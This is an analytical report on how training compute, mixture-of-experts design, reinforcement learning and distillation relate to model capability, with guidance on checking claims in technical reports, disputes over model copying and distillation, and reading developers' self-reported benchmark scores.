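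Adding more experts seems to keep helping until the hardware becomes the limit. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,000 small pretraining runs, in which the loss kept improving even when the model had 128 times as many expert parameters as it used per token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), from Amazon, reports the same result for any fixed number of operations. The limit came from the chips, because models with many experts inactive on each token need more memory and communication, so the chips perform fewer useful operations per hour. In one of the paper's examples, a small cluster with five days available could not complete the planned run if more than 96 per cent of the parameters were inactive. DeepSeek's V4 Pro leaves 97 per cent inactive, though on different hardware.

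Equal FLOP counts therefore don't imply equal results. If Ant's factor of seven held at V4 Pro's scale, V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining would be equivalent to nearly 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a dense model, almost twice what Llama 3.1 405B used. That is a long extrapolation, since V4 Pro used about 2,000 times as much compute as Ant's test model. The number of tokens per parameter also now depends on which parameters are counted. V4 Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter.

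Reinforcement learning has done more to change how much pretraining a capable model needs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason meant that tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance by a factor of ten, though the factor varies by benchmark.

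Developers at first used little compute for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of it, equal to 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. The same study found that performance during reinforcement learning follows a predictable curve, so a developer can forecast a run's final performance from its early results. However, different methods level off at different levels of performance, and a method that does better with little compute can do worse with a lot. An outsider therefore can't estimate capability from the amount of reinforcement learning without also knowing the method.

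Pretraining still affects what reinforcement learning achieves. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, and the larger ones generally gained more from the same compute. The advantage shrank at the top of the range, where the 32-billion-parameter model initially led the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps with the same compute.

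### Why a lower loss doesn't map simply onto tasks

According to the formula, Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 1 per cent in loss, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Forecasters were also bad at predicting MMLU scores. In 2021, 73 of them expected, on average, a best score of 63.4 per cent in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

Many tasks need a chain of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a ten-step problem about 35 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 90 per cent. A small improvement in prediction can therefore have almost no effect on a model's success rate at a task or raise it greatly, depending on where the model starts.

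The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so an improvement in the average can hide a decline in one skill. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect deliberately in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained a family of mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, increasing the number of experts while keeping the active parameters constant. As the number of experts grew, the loss fell steadily and scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose up to a point and then declined.

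Among models with the same training loss, those that used more parameters per token also did better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning and extra compute at answering time did not remove the difference. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning needs plenty of text for each parameter, with a peak around 20 tokens per total parameter, whereas memorising facts benefits from more parameters. Their models were small, so the exact number may not carry over to a run of 10^25 FLOP. But the result shows that a developer can lower the loss with little extra compute by adding experts, yet gain little or nothing in reasoning.

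Outsiders can rarely compare losses between developers. Most developers don't publish them, and a loss depends on the text it is measured on and on how the developer divides that text into tokens.

### How well size has predicted capability

A fair test of whether size predicts capability leaves out models whose compute figures are imputed. The remaining evidence supports a broad correlation. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds a correlation across many models, although he notes that his trends exclude several of the best, such as OpenAI's o1, because they lack a compute estimate. Part of the correlation comes from timing, because newer models tend to be trained with both more compute and better methods.

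*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, compares the eight text models in Meta's Llama 3 family, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months of each other, so their methods hardly differed, and their performance rose with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, did as well as this trend predicted or better, assuming it used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates only three times as much, but it inferred that figure from scores, so the estimate can't independently test the trend.

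Individual models deviate a great deal from the trend. The table lists five well-known cases, with GPT-4 for comparison. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, except those for Wu Dao 2.0 and V4 Pro, which are rough calculations.

| Model | Date | Training compute | Performance for its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0 (BAAI) | June 2021 | perhaps 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Far below what its parameter count suggested |
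| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Point of comparison |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Low |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Previewed April 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, preliminary | Low |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | No figure, very likely less than GPT-4.5 | High |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 1 × 10^25 FLOP, pretraining only | High |

Wu Dao 2.0 is a clear example of a misleading parameter count. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, announced it with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Press reports put its training data at about 2.4 terabytes of text, or roughly 0.6 trillion tokens, plus images. If the model had used every parameter on every token, one pass through the text would have taken about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the 10^25 threshold. But it was a mixture of experts, which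 uses only some of its parameters on each token. With the same share of active parameters as V4 Pro, one pass would have taken about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10^23.

Grok-3 used 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it and its successor, Grok 4, as probably inefficient for their size. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. By the Chinchilla rule, a dense model trained with that much compute needs about 39 trillion tokens, and a mixture of experts needs more, yet DeepSeek used only 33 trillion for V4 Pro a year later. Inexperience may also have contributed, as xAI was less than two years old. xAI hasn't published enough to confirm either explanation.

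Llama 4 Behemoth used about two and a half times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI notes that it did not clearly beat the best models from competing laboratories. This was probably mainly because Meta previewed it about seven months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, when a very large pretraining run gave less of an advantage. Behemoth was also still in training at the time of the comparison.

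GPT-5 is the best-known case of a smaller run producing a better model than a larger one, in this case GPT-4.5. Neither model has a direct compute estimate, so we can say which run was larger but not by how much. Epoch AI attributes the result to reasoning training, which OpenAI could scale up faster on a smaller model. Doing the same on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, suggested in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller model. If GPT-4.5 was on trend, as tmychow argues, pretraining still worked, but reasoning training had become the more efficient way to improve. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would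 soon take up a large share of the total.

V4 Pro is far more capable than GPT-4, though its pretraining used less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute. The main reason is three years of progress in algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that, from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the 37 months between GPT-4 and V4 Pro, that rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 25. V4 Pro also had extensive post-training, and it may have learned from the outputs of stronger models. How much each factor contributed is unclear.

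### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold deficit?

If better methods can make up for that much compute, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might be able to keep up. Epoch AI calls such developers "compute-poor" and gives the example of MiniMax and Z.ai, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. It argues that a compute-poor developer needs methods that help it more than they help its rivals, because a method that makes everyone's compute go twice as far leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

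A company short of chips might invent compute-saving methods itself. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute, and a company with few chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas of this kind. A leading company has more to lose if an experimental design fails in a huge run. But Epoch AI points out that testing ideas takes compute too, and that OpenAI and Google developed most of the major advances, including reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career staff about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices. Some inventions also help companies with more compute the most. Ant found, for example, that mixtures of experts save more as the compute budget grows, although Chinese companies may be the ones that invent such methods.

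A developer that copies the leaders doesn't have to make their discoveries itself. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to the performance of DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, within seven months of the original and with about half the compute. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But the leaders can also copy poorer developers, particularly those that publish their methods. Copying also takes time, since even a company that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for experiments, which suggests that copying hasn't removed the need for them.

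Distillation is the most promising route for a company that is behind, because only such a company has a much stronger model to learn from. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on about 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The examples came to roughly 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA.

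| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The saving depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 per cent on AIME and GPQA. On GPQA, the smallest model scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen2.5 72B implies about 18 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba used the same text for the whole family, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as R1's base model, so it saved no pretraining compute. The 7-billion-parameter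 model would have taken about a quarter of that.

Epoch AI found two further indications across a broader set of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. It used distillation among other methods, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

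Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it, and that the other two routes add little. Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and badly elsewhere, leading companies can withhold their best models, and a developer that wants strong reasoning probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself. Epoch AI calls the evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change the answer.

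The best reply accepts most of this but questions how much the remaining gap matters. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should reach their level about 27 months late. DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro is only three to six months behind. If that is roughly right, copying and distillation make up for most of a tenfold compute deficit. Total compute spending also includes serving customers, so the gap in research compute may be smaller than tenfold. On this view, Epoch AI is right that the followers won't overtake the leaders, but a follower a few months behind still matters a great deal to anyone hoping that only a few companies will have a new capability.

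The reply depends on the measured lag, which may understate the real gap because distillation tends to raise benchmark scores more than general ability. Leaders might also pull away if they keep their best models private or use them to speed up their own research. A developer that relied on copying would then be vulnerable, since its progress depends on access to the models it copies.

### Reading the size of a new run

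An outsider who knows the size and date of a run can start by comparing it with the compute needed at that time to match the original GPT-4. The table calculates that compute by taking Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and halving it every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time.

| Date of release | Compute to match the original GPT-4 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | |
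| March 2024 | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 |
| March 2025 | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 |
| March 2026 | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^23 to 3.5 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024 and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It is close to the central line and was at least as good as the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks. The later rows are less certain because the halving time comes from data that end in 2023. They also leave out the gains from reasoning training, so a model with good post-training can do considerably better than its row implies.

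A competent run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 very probably produces a model much more capable than the original GPT-4. That is no longer impressive, since a run a tenth of that size could do the same. Size is a much weaker guide to how close the model is to the current leaders. V4 Pro and Mistral Large 4 have almost the same number of active parameters and probably used similar compute, but when Large 4 came out six months after V4 Pro, at least five Chinese open-weight models outscored it.

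The range is wide even for models of similar age. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, the average error of Epoch AI's imputed estimates, a factor of 2.2, equals about nine months of progress. The factor of 5 at the upper end of their range equals about a year and a half. Size and date can therefore place a new model's pretraining only to within about a year and a half of progress in either direction, and reasoning training can shift the result by more than that.

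Within that range, the estimate should be higher if the developer has already released strong models, describes extensive reinforcement learning, or had a much stronger model to learn from. It should be lower if this is the developer's first very large run, if the model is dense and was trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, or if the only figure in the announcement is the total number of parameters. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more could plausibly be among the leaders, but Grok-3 is a reason to wait for test results before assuming so.

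## Checking the claims in a technical report

Most of the numbers in the previous two sections came from the developers. Anyone can check some of them by downloading public files and doing simple arithmetic, but others concern events inside the company that left no public record. Technical reports present both kinds with equal confidence, so an outsider has to separate them before deciding how much to believe.

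### What open weights reveal

A developer that publishes a model's weights also publishes a configuration file, a short list of the model's dimensions. Software needs those dimensions to load the parameters, so a false entry would normally stop the model from working. Size and architecture are therefore the safest claims to trust in a report on an open-weight model.

A reader can check Moonshot AI's claim that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters against the model card. The card lists 93 layers, 92 of which contain 896 experts each, and gives each expert's dimensions as 3,584 by 3,072. An expert usually consists of three grids of parameters that size, about 33 million in total. Across 896 experts and 92 layers, that makes 2.72 trillion, nearly all of the claimed total. The 16 experts used for each token account for only about half of K3's 104 billion active parameters.

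When K3 launched, before Moonshot had published the weights, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* wrongly estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, which is about what the experts alone contribute. Anyone who used that number would have underestimated K3's pretraining compute by half.

The configuration also shows that K3 has 69 layers that use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a low-compute method that keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text, and 24 that can access every earlier token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* both take this pattern from the released file. The first paper could not do the same for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model previewed three days after K3, because that model's developer had not disclosed the layout.

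Readers can inspect later versions in the same way. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka compared K3 with K3.1 Pro and found that Moonshot had replaced the attention method in the 24 full-attention layers. So K3.1 Pro differs from K3 in design as well as in the amount of post-training.

The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, comes with the weights too. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Trinity Large's tokenizer encodes 4.84 bytes of English web text per token, against 4.70 for DeepSeek's R1. It does worse than most others on Korean, which they attribute to training it before their multilingual text was ready. Anyone can download the tokenizers and repeat the comparison, or run the model and examine its outputs.

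### What rests on the developer's word

The weights that training produces don't record how much text the developer used, which chips it ran, or how many attempts failed. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes up the same amount of disk space as one of the same design trained on 30 trillion.

Moonshot put K2's token count in the summary at the top of its report. K3's token count does not appear in the launch post, the model card or Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a long summary of the 47-page report. Neurohive notes that Moonshot described how it collected its training data but did not release the data.

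Moonshot reports using 51,219,741 sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which K3 practised and took tests. It also claims that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up low-level chip code late in the project. Outsiders can't count the sandboxes or see who wrote the code, and the exact sandbox figure is no better supported than a rounded one.

| Claim about Kimi K3 | How an outsider can check it | Status |
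|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters | Add up the parameters from the model card and weights | Fits the published dimensions |
| 69 cheap and 24 full attention layers | Read the configuration file | Two independent readings agree |
| Accepts inputs of up to 1 million tokens | Run the model on long texts | Testable with enough hardware |
| About 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2 | Test single components at small scale | Plausible, but mostly Moonshot's word |
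| 51 million sandboxes | No method | Moonshot's word |
| Number of pretraining tokens | No direct method | Missing from the launch post and model card |

Reports seldom quantify failed runs. Arcee writes in its abstract that all three Trinity models "completed training with zero loss spikes", meaning that the training error never suddenly jumped. The K2 report makes the same claim about its own run. Both claims cover only completed runs, and Arcee describes unstable early runs later in its report.

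A developer's admission of a problem is better evidence than a boast, because the developer has little to gain from inventing it. Sirovatka and colleagues describe a tokenizer design that needed about 29 per cent fewer tokens for English but did not produce a better model. One of their rules for splitting numbers took minutes to run on documents with very long strings of digits. Such details don't prove where a model came from, but a team that had only copied someone else's model would have had no reason to run into these problems.

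### The claim that K3 is 2.5 times more efficient

Moonshot's main efficiency claim, "an approximate 2.5× improvement in overall scaling efficiency" over K2, falls between the two groups. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) paraphrased this as 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, which is easy to misread as a claim that K3 scores 2.5 times higher on some test. According to Neurohive, the claim is that K3's recipe reaches the same loss as K2's, on text kept out of training, with about 2.5 times fewer operations.

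Such a claim rests on a tiny difference in loss. By the Chinchilla formula in the previous section, 2.5 times as much compute lowers the loss of a dense model by less than 1 per cent at around 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot chose the test text, and a slightly different choice could therefore shift the efficiency figure noticeably.

The result also depends on how carefully the developer tuned each recipe. Moonshot tuned K3's batch size, learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) and amount of text per parameter. Its own report, according to Neurohive, warns that comparing two methods is unfair if they share settings that suit only one. Outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot tuned K2's recipe as carefully.

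The weights of both models are public, so an independent team could measure their losses on the same new text. To calculate an efficiency ratio from those losses, the team would also need K3's training compute, which it can estimate only within a rough range without a token count.

Parts of the claim have some outside support. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, a model with one of the new components, which lets each layer directly use the outputs of earlier ones, matched an ordinary model with 20 per cent less compute. That is a factor of 1.25, so the other changes would have to supply a factor of two. Moonshot has published code for KDA, and Raschka's notes show that Z.ai uses KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash. A competitor would be unlikely to adopt a method that didn't work, but its adoption doesn't show how large the gain is.

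The overall figure is also unsurprising. K3 came out a year after K2, and at the eight-month halving time from the previous section, a year of ordinary progress gives a factor of about 2.8. Moonshot's claim is close to that, so it gives little reason to think that Moonshot is improving faster than everyone else.

### What American companies withhold

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Arcee all leave gaps in their technical reports, but they disclose far more than the largest American developers. The table compares reports on three open-weight models with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally publish about their flagship models.

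| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | Trinity Large | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google flagships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pretraining tokens | Yes | Not at launch | Yes | No |
| Training chips | Not named | Not named | 2,048 Nvidia B300s | No numbers |
| Training data | General description | Method, without the data | Amounts, and the partner that assembled it | Broad categories |
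| Weights | Open | Open | Open | Closed |

The American companies publish long documents with their models, but these mostly cover safety tests. Outsiders can learn a good deal from them about how a model behaves, but almost nothing about how much work went into building it. Outsiders can also test the model through the developer's paid service, but the developer controls what runs there and can change it without notice.

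Outsiders can compare the weights of an open model with those of other models, but they cannot do this for closed models from companies such as OpenAI and ByteDance. Accusations of copying weights therefore fall on developers that publish their weights, and the lack of accusations against closed developers is no evidence that they built everything themselves.

### Whether the numbers fit together

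When a developer gives several figures for one run, an outsider can check whether they are consistent. Trinity Large's 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP would take 2,048 chips about a week at 10^15 useful operations per second each, the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Arcee therefore had enough hardware for the run it describes. If it had claimed to finish in a day, or in a week on 100 chips, the figures would have been inconsistent.

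This check can rule out a claim but can't confirm one. It works best against careless exaggeration, such as a press release that uses the wrong parameter count in a calculation. It also works better when the figures come from different sources, such as a technical report and a stock exchange filing.

A model's price gives another rough test of its stated size. At two operations per active parameter, K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour and reaches 30 per cent of its peak speed when reading a prompt and 5 per cent when writing an answer, reading a million tokens would cost about $0.40 and writing a million about $2.30. Moonshot charges $3 and $15, or six to eight times as much, so it could afford to serve a model of the stated size.

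A model half as large or several times larger could have the same price, because developers set prices to win customers or ration scarce chips as well as to cover costs. Response speed is an even weaker guide, because it depends on how many users share each group of chips. Price and speed are most useful for closed models, where they may be the only public clues to size, but even there they only rule out extreme values.

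### When one model's weights resemble another's

Training starts from random numbers, so two developers that train separately end up with unrelated parameters even if they use the same architecture. A developer that continues training someone else's model usually leaves many parameters close to their original values. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two lists of parameters, is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other, and about 0 if they are unrelated and their values are spread evenly around zero.

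Comparing two models' parameters can mislead in two ways. A dishonest developer can hide a resemblance by reordering a model's parameters, which doesn't change what the model does. Also, some parameters look alike in almost every model. Four disputes show what such evidence can and can't establish.

In November 2023, 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released a model called Yi-34B. A developer pointed out on its Hugging Face page that Yi had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, with two groups of parameters renamed. 01.AI called the renaming an oversight and restored the original names, but said it had trained the model from scratch. No public Llama model had the same dimensions, so there was no obvious set of weights to copy, and nobody showed that Yi's parameters came from Llama. 01.AI had failed to credit a design, which is much less serious than copying a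 model.

Outsiders discredited the claims for Reflection 70B faster, within days, because its weights were public. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the American start-up HyperWrite, announced it as the best open model in the world and described it as a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. Independent testers ran the published weights and got results no better than those of ordinary Llama models. A private version that Shumer made available did better, but users found signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, later denied that the private version had used Claude but conceded that a bug in the scoring code had inflated some of the results. Outsiders never reproduced the original scores.

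The dispute over whether Huawei based its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen is still unresolved. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI measured how widely the attention parameters were spread in each layer of the model. The pattern across layers had a correlation of 0.927 with that of Qwen2.5 14B, which the group took as evidence that Huawei had started from Qwen. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying it had trained the model on Ascend chips without building on another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. An anonymous author claiming to belong to the Pangu team then alleged that the team had copied Qwen models.

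HonestAGI's measure reduces billions of parameters to a few dozen numbers, and models with similar designs and training methods might produce similar patterns without any copying. The correlation is a reason to investigate, but nobody with access to Huawei's training records has published an investigation. A careful forecaster would give Pangu Pro MoE less weight as evidence of what Huawei can train.

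In the first days of 2026, the South Korean company Upstage faced a similar accusation over Solar Open, a model with about 100 billion parameters that it had built under a government programme for home-grown AI. The head of a rival company, Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived the model from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. He cited a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between the two models' normalisation parameters, which rescale the signals passing through each layer.

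Cosine similarity can mislead when applied to normalisation parameters, because they are normally all positive and similar in size. If two unrelated lists of positive numbers have the same average m and the same spread s, their cosine similarity is roughly m² / (m² + s²), or 0.96 when the spread is one-fifth of the average. One might therefore expect a value of 0.97 from two models with nothing in common. Normalisation parameters also make up a tiny share of a model.

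Upstage called a public meeting within about a day and showed its training logs and earlier saved versions of the model. The accuser apologised soon afterwards. These records are much stronger evidence than any comparison of finished weights, because someone who had only copied a model would have to forge a consistent training history. Few developers show them to outsiders, and Upstage did so only under pressure.

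### Training on a competitor's answers

A developer can also train its own weights on text written by a competitor's model. Comparing weights doesn't reveal this, since the copied material is in the training data. The main evidence is in the competitor's records of who used its service.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were distilling its models. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic bars competitors from using Claude in this way and does not offer it in China.

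Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* breaks down the total:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools in long tasks |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

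The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) summarises the evidence as internet addresses, account data, patterns of use and reports from unnamed industry partners. Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in its findings. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model concerned. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its launch.

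None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, noted that DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's memo either. Their silence doesn't confirm the accusation, but it leaves readers with only one side's account.

Anthropic is well placed to know that someone sent millions of repetitive prompts, and its description is detailed enough to take seriously. But outsiders can't inspect its logs, and Anthropic had to rely partly on inference to link the accounts to particular companies. The logs also can't show how a company used Claude's answers. Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion too, and Liu reports that it used the episode to argue for export controls, on the grounds that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips.

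The volume of alleged copying gives an idea of how much it could have contributed. DeepSeek distilled R1 using 800,000 examples that averaged about 5,000 tokens each. If the Claude exchanges were that long, all 16 million would total about 80 billion tokens, or a quarter of 1 per cent of V4 Pro's pretraining text, which is too little to have replaced pretraining. But MiniMax's alleged share is 16 times the number of examples used to distil R1, and Moonshot's is about four times that number, which is plenty to shape post-training. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number used to distil R1, so if Anthropic's count is complete, Claude's answers explain little of DeepSeek's progress.

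Similar accusations followed K3's release in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the US distillation claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, is also an investor in Moonshot. Technical innovations don't rule out distillation, because a company can invent a better architecture and still train it partly on a competitor's outputs. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

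### Why it matters where a model came from

A distilled or copied model is as capable as tests show it to be. Its origin matters for predicting which companies will have the next capability, but not for counting those that have one today. A developer that started from another company's weights has shown that it can do post-training, but not that it can keep thousands of chips working on a pretraining run. A developer that pretrained its own model and then trained it on a competitor's answers has shown that it can pretrain, though it has the dependence on access described in the previous section.

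Anyone can reuse published methods, and the company that published them can't take them back. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that K3 uses a compressed form of attention that DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, and that it improves on DeepSeek's way of sharing work among experts.

K3 is good evidence that Moonshot can pretrain at this scale, because it was the largest open-weight model when it came out and there was no public model of that shape to copy. There is more doubt about its post-training. Neurohive reports that Moonshot used specialised models from earlier Kimi generations to produce many of the example answers for K3. It then trained nine specialist versions of K3 and combined them into one. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot had trained earlier models on Claude's answers, K3 may have gained some of Claude's abilities through those models, even if Moonshot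 never trained K3 on Claude's answers directly.

Moonshot's accusers, Anthropic and OpenAI, could provide a better test than any technical report by blocking large-scale extraction of their models' answers. If Moonshot's models then keep improving at the same rate, the copied answers were not essential. If progress slows soon after access ends, they probably were, though a chip shortage could also slow progress.

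## Reading benchmark scores that developers report themselves

Developers present a new model mainly through a table of benchmark scores. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat many of the tests, so a developer that invents scores risks quick exposure, as Matt Shumer's company did with Reflection 70B. A more common problem is a true score that means less than it seems to.

The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, is a good one to practise on. It compares Astra with up to five other models across 40 rows, and its footnotes give many details about how OpenAI ran the tests.

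### How much is luck

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a model that does well on one sample may do worse on another of the same difficulty. The fewer the questions, the more luck matters. Suppose that on the mathematics test AIME, which has 30 questions a year, model A answers 27 correctly (90 per cent) and model B answers 29 (96.7 per cent). The two-question difference could be luck, even though it would look like a clear win for B in a launch table.

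A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson method, which suits short tests and high scores, calculates it like this:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 74 to 97 per cent for A and from 83 to 99 per cent for B, so the two mostly overlap. If the models were equally good and their four wrong answers fell at random, one model would have at least three of the four about 61 per cent of the time. A test would need about 215 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Running the same 30 questions several times evens out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions.

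FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is nearly as short. Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent, which is consistent with 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41. By the same calculation, two equally good models would differ by at least four problems about one time in five.

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed several scores after publication. Within three hours, Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent, a difference of four problems. It was 83 per cent the next day and later returned to 87.8. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model,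 the set-up and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of questions in the internal test, so outsiders can't calculate its margin of error.

### Which tests and rivals a developer shows

A developer chooses which results to publish and can leave out unflattering ones without stating anything false. In OpenAI's table, 13 of the 40 rows contain no score for any competitor's model. Eight rows are labelled internal tests, which outsiders cannot run. Fable 5.1, the strongest rival on the combined index in the same table, appears in only 17 rows.

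OpenAI's table leaves Fable 5.1's score blank on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, where Astra scores 67. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70. OpenAI may not have had the score when it compiled the table, since Anthropic had only just released the model. The table does include two rows in which Astra clearly loses to Fable 5.1, so OpenAI didn't select only flattering results.

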